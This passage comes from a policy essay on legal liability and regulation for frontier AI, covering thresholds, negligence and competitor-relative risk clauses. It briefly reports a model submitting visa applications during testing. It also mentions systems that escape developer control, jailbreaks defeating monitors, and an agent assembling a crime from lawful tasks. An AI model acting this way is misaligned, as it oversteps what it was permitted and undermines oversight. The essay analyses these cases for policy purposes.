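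The task force that oversees the accord has shown more interest in small incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October it told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. An Anthropic model had prompted this by submitting visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A few stray visa applications are not a catastrophe, but a developer that learns of them early may be able to fix the problem before a more capable model does something worse.

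### What the numbers settle

Because SB 53 uses thresholds, a company can tell whether the law applies from its revenue and roughly how much computing it used. It also does not have to argue about whether a trivial setback counts as harm. But a company just below a cutoff escapes most of the duties even if its model is as dangerous as that of a company just above it. A small developer that builds a companion app might have no duties under SB 53.

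SB 53's figure of 50 people sets the size of the harm but not its probability. The law covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Two companies could assign the same probability to the same disaster and disagree about whether the risk is material.

Thresholds also leave out harm that accumulates. Suppose a company's assistant has a million users and contributes to a severe crisis in 100 of them over a year, each in a separate conversation. That is twice the number of people in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm doesn't qualify because there is no single incident and probably no listed act. In the EU, each crisis could be a serious incident if it seriously harmed the user's health. If a companion persona made another 10,000 users somewhat lonelier, the company would probably not have to report it in any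 of the three jurisdictions. Putting a dollar value on the loneliness would not bring it under SB 53, because the $1 billion threshold covers only property.

One reason to treat catastrophes differently is that they may be impossible to reverse, while a slow harm leaves time to respond. Another is that a law requiring a report on every unhappy user would produce many useless reports. OpenAI similarly says its high bar is meant to ensure that the worst risks get enough attention. But slow harms leave time to respond only if somebody measures them, and none of these American rules requires the kind of trial that would detect growing loneliness.

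OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how such harms can drop out of a policy. The first version of its framework included a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies because it did not fit the new criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for a wider social response did not excuse OpenAI from acting itself. Harm from persuasion might be severe in total and still fail the fifth test if it spread gradually and people could partly undo it.

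The EU's rules have brought back part of the subject. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations in California and Europe, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. OpenAI says its older framework also covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the promise to halt development at Critical is one of those practices, breaking it might carry no penalty under SB 53.

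OpenAI tests for some psychological harms that its thresholds do not cover. Astra's system card includes tests of emotional reliance among users under 18, and Astra did better on them than its predecessor. The card does not give a minimum score for release, so the tests do not oblige OpenAI to act on a bad result.

Lawmakers can also write duties for a particular product. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. It applies regardless of how much computing the company used. But the procedure depends on what a user types, so a user who is gradually losing touch with friends may never trigger it.

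### The OECD's broader list

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards that have no numerical threshold. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms covered are injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD reserves the term "serious incident" for worse cases, such as a death.

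These definitions fit slow harms better. A series of events can count as one incident, so a year of conversations that damaged a user's health would qualify, and harm to communities could include people seeing each other less. But the phrase "could plausibly lead to" is very broad. The OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards includes the launch of Astra (*OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*, 2026) and the disputed reorganisation of a safety team (*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). Both entries may be useful to someone studying AI risk, but a law that required a formal response to every staffing change would be unworkable.

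The monitor also relies on news articles, so it can miss harms that the definitions cover. Journalists are far more likely to write about a model that hacks a company than about a user who now sees friends only once a month. To cover that user, a regulator could use the OECD's broad list to decide what companies must look for, and require action when a harm is measured, such as when people with the assistant end up lonelier in a trial than people without it.

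## How much care is enough?

With numerical thresholds, a company knows when a duty begins, but the duty doesn't cover whatever falls outside them. The main alternative is a duty of reasonable care, which has no list of harms and no cutoff. A court decides afterwards whether the company took enough precautions. Lawyers call the required level of precaution the standard of care. In the United States and many other countries, this duty already applies to almost everyone through the law of negligence, which makes people pay for injuries they carelessly cause.

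### The four parts of a negligence claim

Imagine that a user of the company's assistant attempts suicide after months of conversations with it, and then sues. The user has to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company owed the user reasonable care. Courts usually accept this when someone's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm.
2. Breach: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Perhaps it had no way to notice that a user was talking about suicide.
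3. Causation: the injury would probably not have happened without the breach, and the two are closely enough connected.
4. Damage: the user suffered a kind of injury that the law compensates.

A user who only became lonelier would probably fail on the fourth point, because American courts restrict claims for emotional harm without physical injury.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will decide negligence claims over chatbots and will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Suppose a trial finds 400 severe crises per million people without the assistant and 500 with it. If the assistant prevents no crises, it causes 100 of the 500. There is then a one in five chance that it harmed any given one of those 500 people, but a claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely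 than not. If statistics were the only evidence, all 500 would lose. Saved conversations can help a claimant, especially if the assistant encouraged the act.

### The Hand formula

A case about a barge supplies the best-known test for breach. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Someone on board could have called for help in time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). On this test, people are negligent if they skip a precaution when:

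B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose the company could delay a powerful new model for a month of safety tests, at a cost of $40 million. The delay would reduce the chance that the model contributes to a $100 billion loss, perhaps through a cyberattack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss would fall from $100 million to $10 million. This $90 million reduction exceeds the cost of the delay, so the company has a duty to delay.

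If both probabilities are ten times too high, the delay saves only $9 million and the company may release the model on schedule. An error of that size is easy to make, since nobody has a long record of AI disasters to calculate the odds from. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to prefer the lower figures.

If the company thinks the two sets of figures are equally likely, the expected saving is $49.5 million, halfway between them, and it still has a duty to delay and run the tests. It could skip them only if it were at least about 62 per cent confident in the lower figures.

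The formula also limits how much care a company owes. Economists define the efficient level of care as the point where a little more precaution would cost as much as it is worth to society (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If a second month of tests also cost $40 million and cut the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it would save $5 million, so the company would not owe it.

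Some of these quantities are hard to agree on. Calculating L requires putting a price on each death, and B should include what users lose by waiting for a useful model, a loss that a company could exaggerate. The formula also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, although a society could absorb the smaller loss much more easily. American juries rarely do the calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

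### When everyone else is careless too

A company cannot always defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors do. Hand rejected that defence in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

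Common practice still counts as evidence of what is reasonable, and courts have traditionally given it much more weight in medical malpractice cases. A developer that skips a common precaution will have trouble explaining why, because its competitors have shown that they can afford it. But a developer that never tests whether its assistant makes people lonelier cannot defend itself just by showing that no other developer does.

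Courts could also examine the product itself. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes treating an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the care its makers took. For the assistant, a court would check whether it could recognise talk of suicide and how it then responded. This is good evidence of what the company built, but it doesn't show what a better safeguard would have cost, which a court also needs to know to apply the Hand formula.

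### Losses too large to pay for

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company less reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for all the damage. Suppose the company with the new model is worth $10 billion. If it skips the delay and disaster follows, its victims can collect at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million instead of $100 million. Skipping the $40 million delay therefore makes financial sense. The threat of liability alone would make the delay worthwhile only if the company were worth more than $40 billion.

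Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout gives this as one of several reasons frontier developers may take too little care, along with the race for market share, overconfident founders and the expectation of a government rescue.

Insurance can restore the incentive. If the law required the company to insure the full $100 billion, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $100 million without the delay and $10 million with it. The company would then save $90 million in premiums by spending $40 million on the delay. The insurer must estimate the same uncertain probabilities, but it loses money if its estimates are too low. It can also inspect the company, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse coverage until the company improves its safeguards.

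But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else bears the cost. Trout asks when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh this effect. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that hit people other than a company's customers, because the threat of losing customers does little to make companies prevent them.

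Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal mandate. It would encourage a few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, to cover catastrophic risks. It would forbid pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the argument about incentives is sound. The harder problem is that an insurer may not have $100 billion either. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, but federal law still caps their combined liability at roughly $16 billion.

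### Setting a maximum risk

Regulators in some industries set a target for the probability of the worst accidents instead of leaving the whole question to courts. Aviation regulators expect the probability of a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to be about 1 in a billion per flight hour. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the core. They also aim for living near a plant to add no more than 0.1 per cent to a person's risk of dying in an accident.

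Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers combine the failure rates of its parts instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers also use several layers of safeguards, but they cannot safely multiply the probabilities this way, because a trick that gets past a model's own refusals might also get past the system that monitors it.

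Frontier AI has no agreed figure for acceptable risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend that companies first decide how much risk would be too much. For example, a company might limit how much a model can raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Because such probabilities are hard to estimate, they advise companies to use these limits to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. The EU's code of practice similarly calls for companies to define acceptable risk in advance but lets them choose the level.

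After its delay, the new model would have the same 1 in 10,000 figure as the reactor benchmark, but the two figures measure different risks. The reactor's is the chance of core damage in a year of operation, and a damaged core need not release much radiation. The model's is the chance that a single release causes a disaster with a $100 billion loss. With fifty such releases a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be about 1 in 200.

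A fixed limit also differs from the Hand formula because it doesn't take cost into account. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company would have to delay even if the delay cost $500 million. But a company already below the limit could refuse a cheap precaution that would make its model much safer.

British safety regulators combine the two approaches. They set an upper limit on risk, and below it they still expect companies to reduce risks unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than ten times the benefit, the company would have to delay its model even on the lower estimates, because the $40 million cost of delay is less than ten times the $9 million benefit. This rule seems better for catastrophic risks from AI than the plain formula, since it allows for large errors in the probabilities.

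### California's vetoed bill

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a statutory duty of care on developers of frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose such a risk. The change tied the duty more clearly to a developer's conduct than to its confidence about the outcome.

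The bill would also have had courts consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with similar companies' plans, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. A developer could have cited its competitors' plans as evidence, but, as in the *T.J. Hooper* case, matching them would not have proved that it took enough care.

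Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and so could give the public a false sense of security. This objection applies to the threshold more than to the duty of reasonable care. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept a computing threshold but left out the general duty of care.

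### The Senate's duty of care

The idea returned in Washington in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of these risks.

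Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. This would have filled a gap in negligence law, which usually doesn't require a company to prove anything until somebody gets hurt and sues. But Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

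Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) soon reported a split over how far the proposal should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was among those with concerns. On 14 September, President Trump said existing powers were adequate. Two days later, 20 organisations sent senators a letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also signed. The signatories wanted the government, not companies, to set binding standards, and asked Congress to require independent audits and leave states free to go further.

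By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quoted the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still in committee as members prepare for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Some Democrats would rather make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a draft House bill that would do so.

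### Chatbots and suicide

People are already suing under existing law. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long use of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google. Tech Policy Press lists negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability among the claims. Under strict liability, even a careful seller can be liable for a defective product.

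In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. At this stage a judge must assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so Conway did not decide whether the companies had been careless. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide that question.

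Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes it as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harms from AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins may give plaintiffs false hope, or that such lawsuits may eventually overwhelm the industry. The ruling supports the first view on duty, but it barely addresses breach or causation, where many claims could still fail.

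San Francisco Superior Court may give the next answers in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brings together suits against OpenAI from several counties. The suits concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion describing eight of them. Of those eight, five involve deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four rely on negligence per se, a doctrine that lets a plaintiff prove breach by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. Under this doctrine, a specific statute that a regulator enforces can also settle part of a private claim.

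More cases are pending. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned overlap with state court cases, not the standard of care. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

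### Executives' warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that hack third parties or can escape their developers' control. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

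The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei estimates a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

In a negligence case, such remarks would help to prove that a catastrophe was foreseeable, but they would do much less to prove breach. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, while the Hand formula requires an estimate of how much a particular precaution would reduce the risk. One company stopping alone might not reduce it much, because its competitors might carry on, although the plaintiffs partly avoid this problem by suing five companies at once. The formula is also a poor guide when the possible loss is human extinction. Almost any precaution then looks justified unless it barely changes the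 probability, so the verdict depends on whose probability estimate the court accepts.

The nonprofits claim that they were injured themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. This is not an ordinary negligence claim, and they don't have to trace a particular victim's injury to a particular mistake. Their strategy could lead executives to keep their fears to themselves, but hiding a known danger also carries legal risks. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI for deceptive practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous.

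Public officials are also asking courts to control future development. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sued the company over alleged harm to users. According to Tuoi Tre News, those states want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. That condition would be even harder to apply than "reasonable care", because there is no agreement on what would satisfy it.

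### Do flexible standards give enough notice?

The usual complaint about the reasonable care standard is that companies learn what it requires only after they have violated it. Governor Hochul made a similar complaint about New York's original ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Jurors also know that the disaster happened, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. Juries in different states may reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguard. A large company can hire lawyers to guess what juries will decide, while a small one may abandon a useful product.

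On the other hand, a specific rule can lead companies to guard against the wrong thing if its drafters misjudge the danger. California's lawmakers could set a threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, but they could not list every design that might worsen a teenager's depression. A duty of reasonable care covers such a design as soon as a company has reason to know about the risk. It also gives companies less opportunity to stay just below a cutoff. Drivers already live with a similar standard, since they must slow down in fog even when they are under the speed limit.

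Careful driving is easier to define, however, because courts have decided many cases about it. Standards become clearer as judges and juries apply them, but a settlement like Garcia's clarifies almost nothing. Until more AI cases reach a verdict, the complaint about notice has some force, especially against heavy penalties for conduct that nobody had identified as careless.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem without writing a complete list of precautions. They could require a developer to record, before each major release, the main risks it considered, its estimates of their probability and size, and the precautions it rejected, with their costs. An independent reviewer could check the estimates. The developer would know in advance what it had to record, and a court could judge the developer's decision by what the developer knew at the time.

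## Who is responsible when others do the harm, or would do it anyway?

A company that took too little care may still deny responsibility by saying that a user did the damage, that too many firms worked on the product for any one to be at fault, or that a competitor would have released something just as dangerous.

Suppose the company publishes its assistant's weights. A fraudster retrains the model to run romance scams. A startup turns it into a companion app, removes the safeguards for suicidal users because they interrupt the conversation, and rents servers from a cloud provider to run it. One of the app's users then attempts suicide.

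### A user did it

In negligence law, a later act by someone else can break the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury. Lawyers call this an intervening act or, in the United States, a superseding cause. A driver who carelessly breaks a pedestrian's leg has to pay for the injury, but probably not for the watch that a thief steals from the pedestrian's hospital room.

People whose carelessness allows someone else to commit a crime can sometimes be liable for the harm. In 1962, three officers in charge of a group of young offenders on an English island went to bed, and seven of the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords ruled that the government could be liable, because the officers should have expected something like this if they left the boys unwatched. American courts follow a similar principle, that someone else's misconduct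 does not excuse a careless act if the danger of that misconduct is what made the act careless.

Responsibility therefore depends largely on whether the misuse was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer would have expected it without intending it. Developers can easily foresee that people will remove safeguards from published models. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, describes a pilot benchmark that found almost no guardrails in "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests.

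The company is liable for harm it could foresee only if it skipped a reasonable precaution. Carmakers know that some buyers will speed, and that alone doesn't make them liable. Keeping the weights private may be the only effective precaution against the romance scams, because a scammer needs little more than a model that is good at friendly conversation. For the companion app, the company could have trained the model itself to respond well to suicidal users, instead of relying on a separate filter that anyone can delete.

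American courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jails that had the person in their care. A chatbot company is not a hospital, but the exception more plausibly applies if the company invites people to rely on its product when they are in distress.

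Blaming the user also gets harder as AI systems do more on their own. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal. The agent pursues it by hiring people online to do jobs that add up to a crime. The user did not ask for a crime, and the people hired may not know they are committing one. Krook would make developers liable for some public harms even without proof of intent. Someone could then be held responsible, but careful developers would also have to pay for some accidents they could not have predicted.

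### Nobody did it alone

The startup can blame the company for building a model that people get attached to. The company can blame the startup for removing the safeguards, and the cloud provider can say it only supplied the servers. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a bad outcome that it becomes hard to find anyone responsible for it.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). The engineers often did not regard the questions in responsible AI guidelines as theirs to answer, and some thought the work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere.

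In an earlier interview study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), even developers who were committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users. One who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing, perhaps because the users were easier to picture. Interviews like these cannot establish how common the attitude is. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), it can persist after something goes wrong because firms keep poor records across the chain, so each can plausibly blame another. This creates a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that the same thing happens between teams and levels of management inside one organisation.

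*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the case of the companion app, the division might look like this:

| | Contribution | Knowledge | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that published the weights | Built the model | Results of its own tests, but nothing about the app's users | The model and its documentation, until publication |
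| Startup | Removed the safeguards and sold the app | Users' conversations and complaints | Almost everything about the app |
| Cloud provider | Supplied computing power | Little, unless somebody complains | Whether the app stays online |

The startup is the most responsible. The company's duties come earlier and include sharing what it knows. If its own trial found that a companion persona made people lonelier, it should publish that finding with the weights, because the startup may be too small to run such a trial. The cloud provider's duty might begin only when it receives a credible complaint.

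Parties that share responsibility for a harm can each be held responsible for all of it. Under joint and several liability, which many American states still apply in some form, an injured person can collect full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who can then seek contributions from the others. This gives each firm a reason to check who it is dealing with.

### A competitor would have done it

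Suppose a rival was about to publish an equally dangerous model. If the company had not published its own, the startup would have used the rival's, and the user would have been no better off. On the counterfactual comparative account, the company's decision to publish therefore did the user no overall harm. This is an example of the preemption problem, with the rival as the backup cause.

Companies usually make this argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists or would exist anyway. The size of that risk depends on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines, including what people can do without AI, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but object to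 using a competitor's model as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

At least six of the 13 safety frameworks companies had published by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly. The table gives three of them, along with the policy Anthropic adopted later.

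| Framework | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An adjustment must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | OpenAI may relax safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "not possess capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" | Google may lower security for such a model if the others have weaker security |
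| Meta, February 2025 | The threat "would not occur without this particular model" | A model that meets this test reaches the critical threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry do not bind Anthropic alone |

OpenAI attaches further conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

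According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits it to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it has a clear lead. If its competitors can all make such a case, Anthropic must match them or wait. The policy contains no commitment for what seems the most dangerous situation, when a careless rival is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

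There is a good case for clauses like these. If criminals can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a company that blocks the same requests may inconvenience security researchers and stop very few attacks. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. A promise to match competitors' safeguards could also encourage those competitors to adopt them, since they would know they wouldn't fall behind by being cautious.

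But to apply such a clause honestly, a company has to know how its models and safeguards compare with a rival's. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to evaluate even their own. Even an accurate comparison would not prove that relaxing safeguards is harmless. Attackers may not have heard of the riskier model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by combining both models.

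Each company can also cite the others. If two companies both plan to drop a safeguard and each predicts that the other will, both can claim to make no difference, and users lose the safeguard at both. OpenAI's clause partly avoids this because it requires an actual release by a rival, whereas Anthropic's 2025 version also covered rivals about to reach a threshold. Even so, the other companies can weaken their safeguards toward the level of the least careful one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors.

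Small increases in risk add up as well. If ten companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated the mistake of ignoring small increases with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, nobody notices the effect of any one bandit, but the villagers get no lunch.

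### Complicity without making a difference

People can share responsibility for a wrong that would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrongdoing is accountable for what the group does, whether or not their part made a difference. English criminal law treats accessories similarly. Krook cites a ruling that a man who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has given enough encouragement, even though the killer had already made up his mind.

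Both views require a certain intention, so they do not make a developer complicit in everything people do with its model. The company never joined the fraudster's plan. It would come much closer to complicity if it learned that the startup's app was harming people and kept giving the startup technical support. Some philosophers think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, even for someone who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose.

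The competitor argument therefore cannot prove that a company is innocent, but it can still affect what the company should do. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will get the job. Williams thought George should not decide only by comparing outcomes, because he has to answer for what he himself does. A reader can agree and still think that George should consider the outcomes among other things.

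A party is sometimes legally liable for harm that would have happened without it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a worker who got cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused it. Precautions at one mine alone would not have saved him, yet courts in some places would hold all five liable.

### Publishing the assistant's weights

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a marginal-risk test for publishing a model's weights. The developer specifies a threat, then asks how large the risk already is without the new model and how well existing defences work. The developer then looks for evidence that the new model adds to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states its assumptions.

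Suppose companion apps built on an existing open model have 500,000 users and cause a severe crisis in one user in 10,000 each year, or 50 people. After the company publishes its weights, apps built on them also attract 500,000 users. Of these, 300,000 leave the older apps and 200,000 have never used a companion app. If the new apps are as dangerous as the old ones, the total rises from 50 crises a year to 70. The marginal risk is 20 crises a year, even though the new apps cause 50.

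The company could claim zero marginal risk only if all its users would otherwise have used a rival's model. Williams and colleagues make the same point about accidents such as bad health advice, which increase with the number of people exposed. If the new apps are twice as dangerous because they are more engaging, the total rises to 120, so the marginal risk is 70.

Both ways of counting are useful. The company should consider the marginal figure when it decides whether to publish, because that is the difference its decision makes. But a person harmed by one of the new apps should not lose a claim only because an older app might have harmed them instead, just as a hired killer cannot defend himself by showing that the client had a second killer waiting.

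On these figures, publishing the weights is justified only if the benefits outweigh at least 20 severe crises a year, and the company cannot withdraw the weights if its estimate is too low. It could first offer the model to a few app makers through its own servers and measure what happens to their users. This would take time, but it would replace guesses about switching and danger with data.

### Moonshot's precaution

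In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot took a precaution whose effect it could measure. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
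|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. The released model met this marginal-risk standard on this test because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. But it solved well over twice as many tasks as Moonshot's own previous model. A later developer could cite DeepSeek's score in the same way, so the standard stops any one release from raising the maximum but allows many companies to approach it.

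The precaution lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points on a skill that defenders also use to find flaws before attackers do. The model remained competitive elsewhere. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. To tell whether the cuts also reduced its coding ability, we would need a coding score for the version without them. Someone with suitable data might also be able to retrain the lost skill. Even so, Moonshot gave up some capability in a model that nobody can recall after release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition makes such precautions impossible.

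### From acting alone to joint rules

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by hurrying, whatever the others do, but all of them would prefer everyone to slow down. It may seem unfair to ask one company to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

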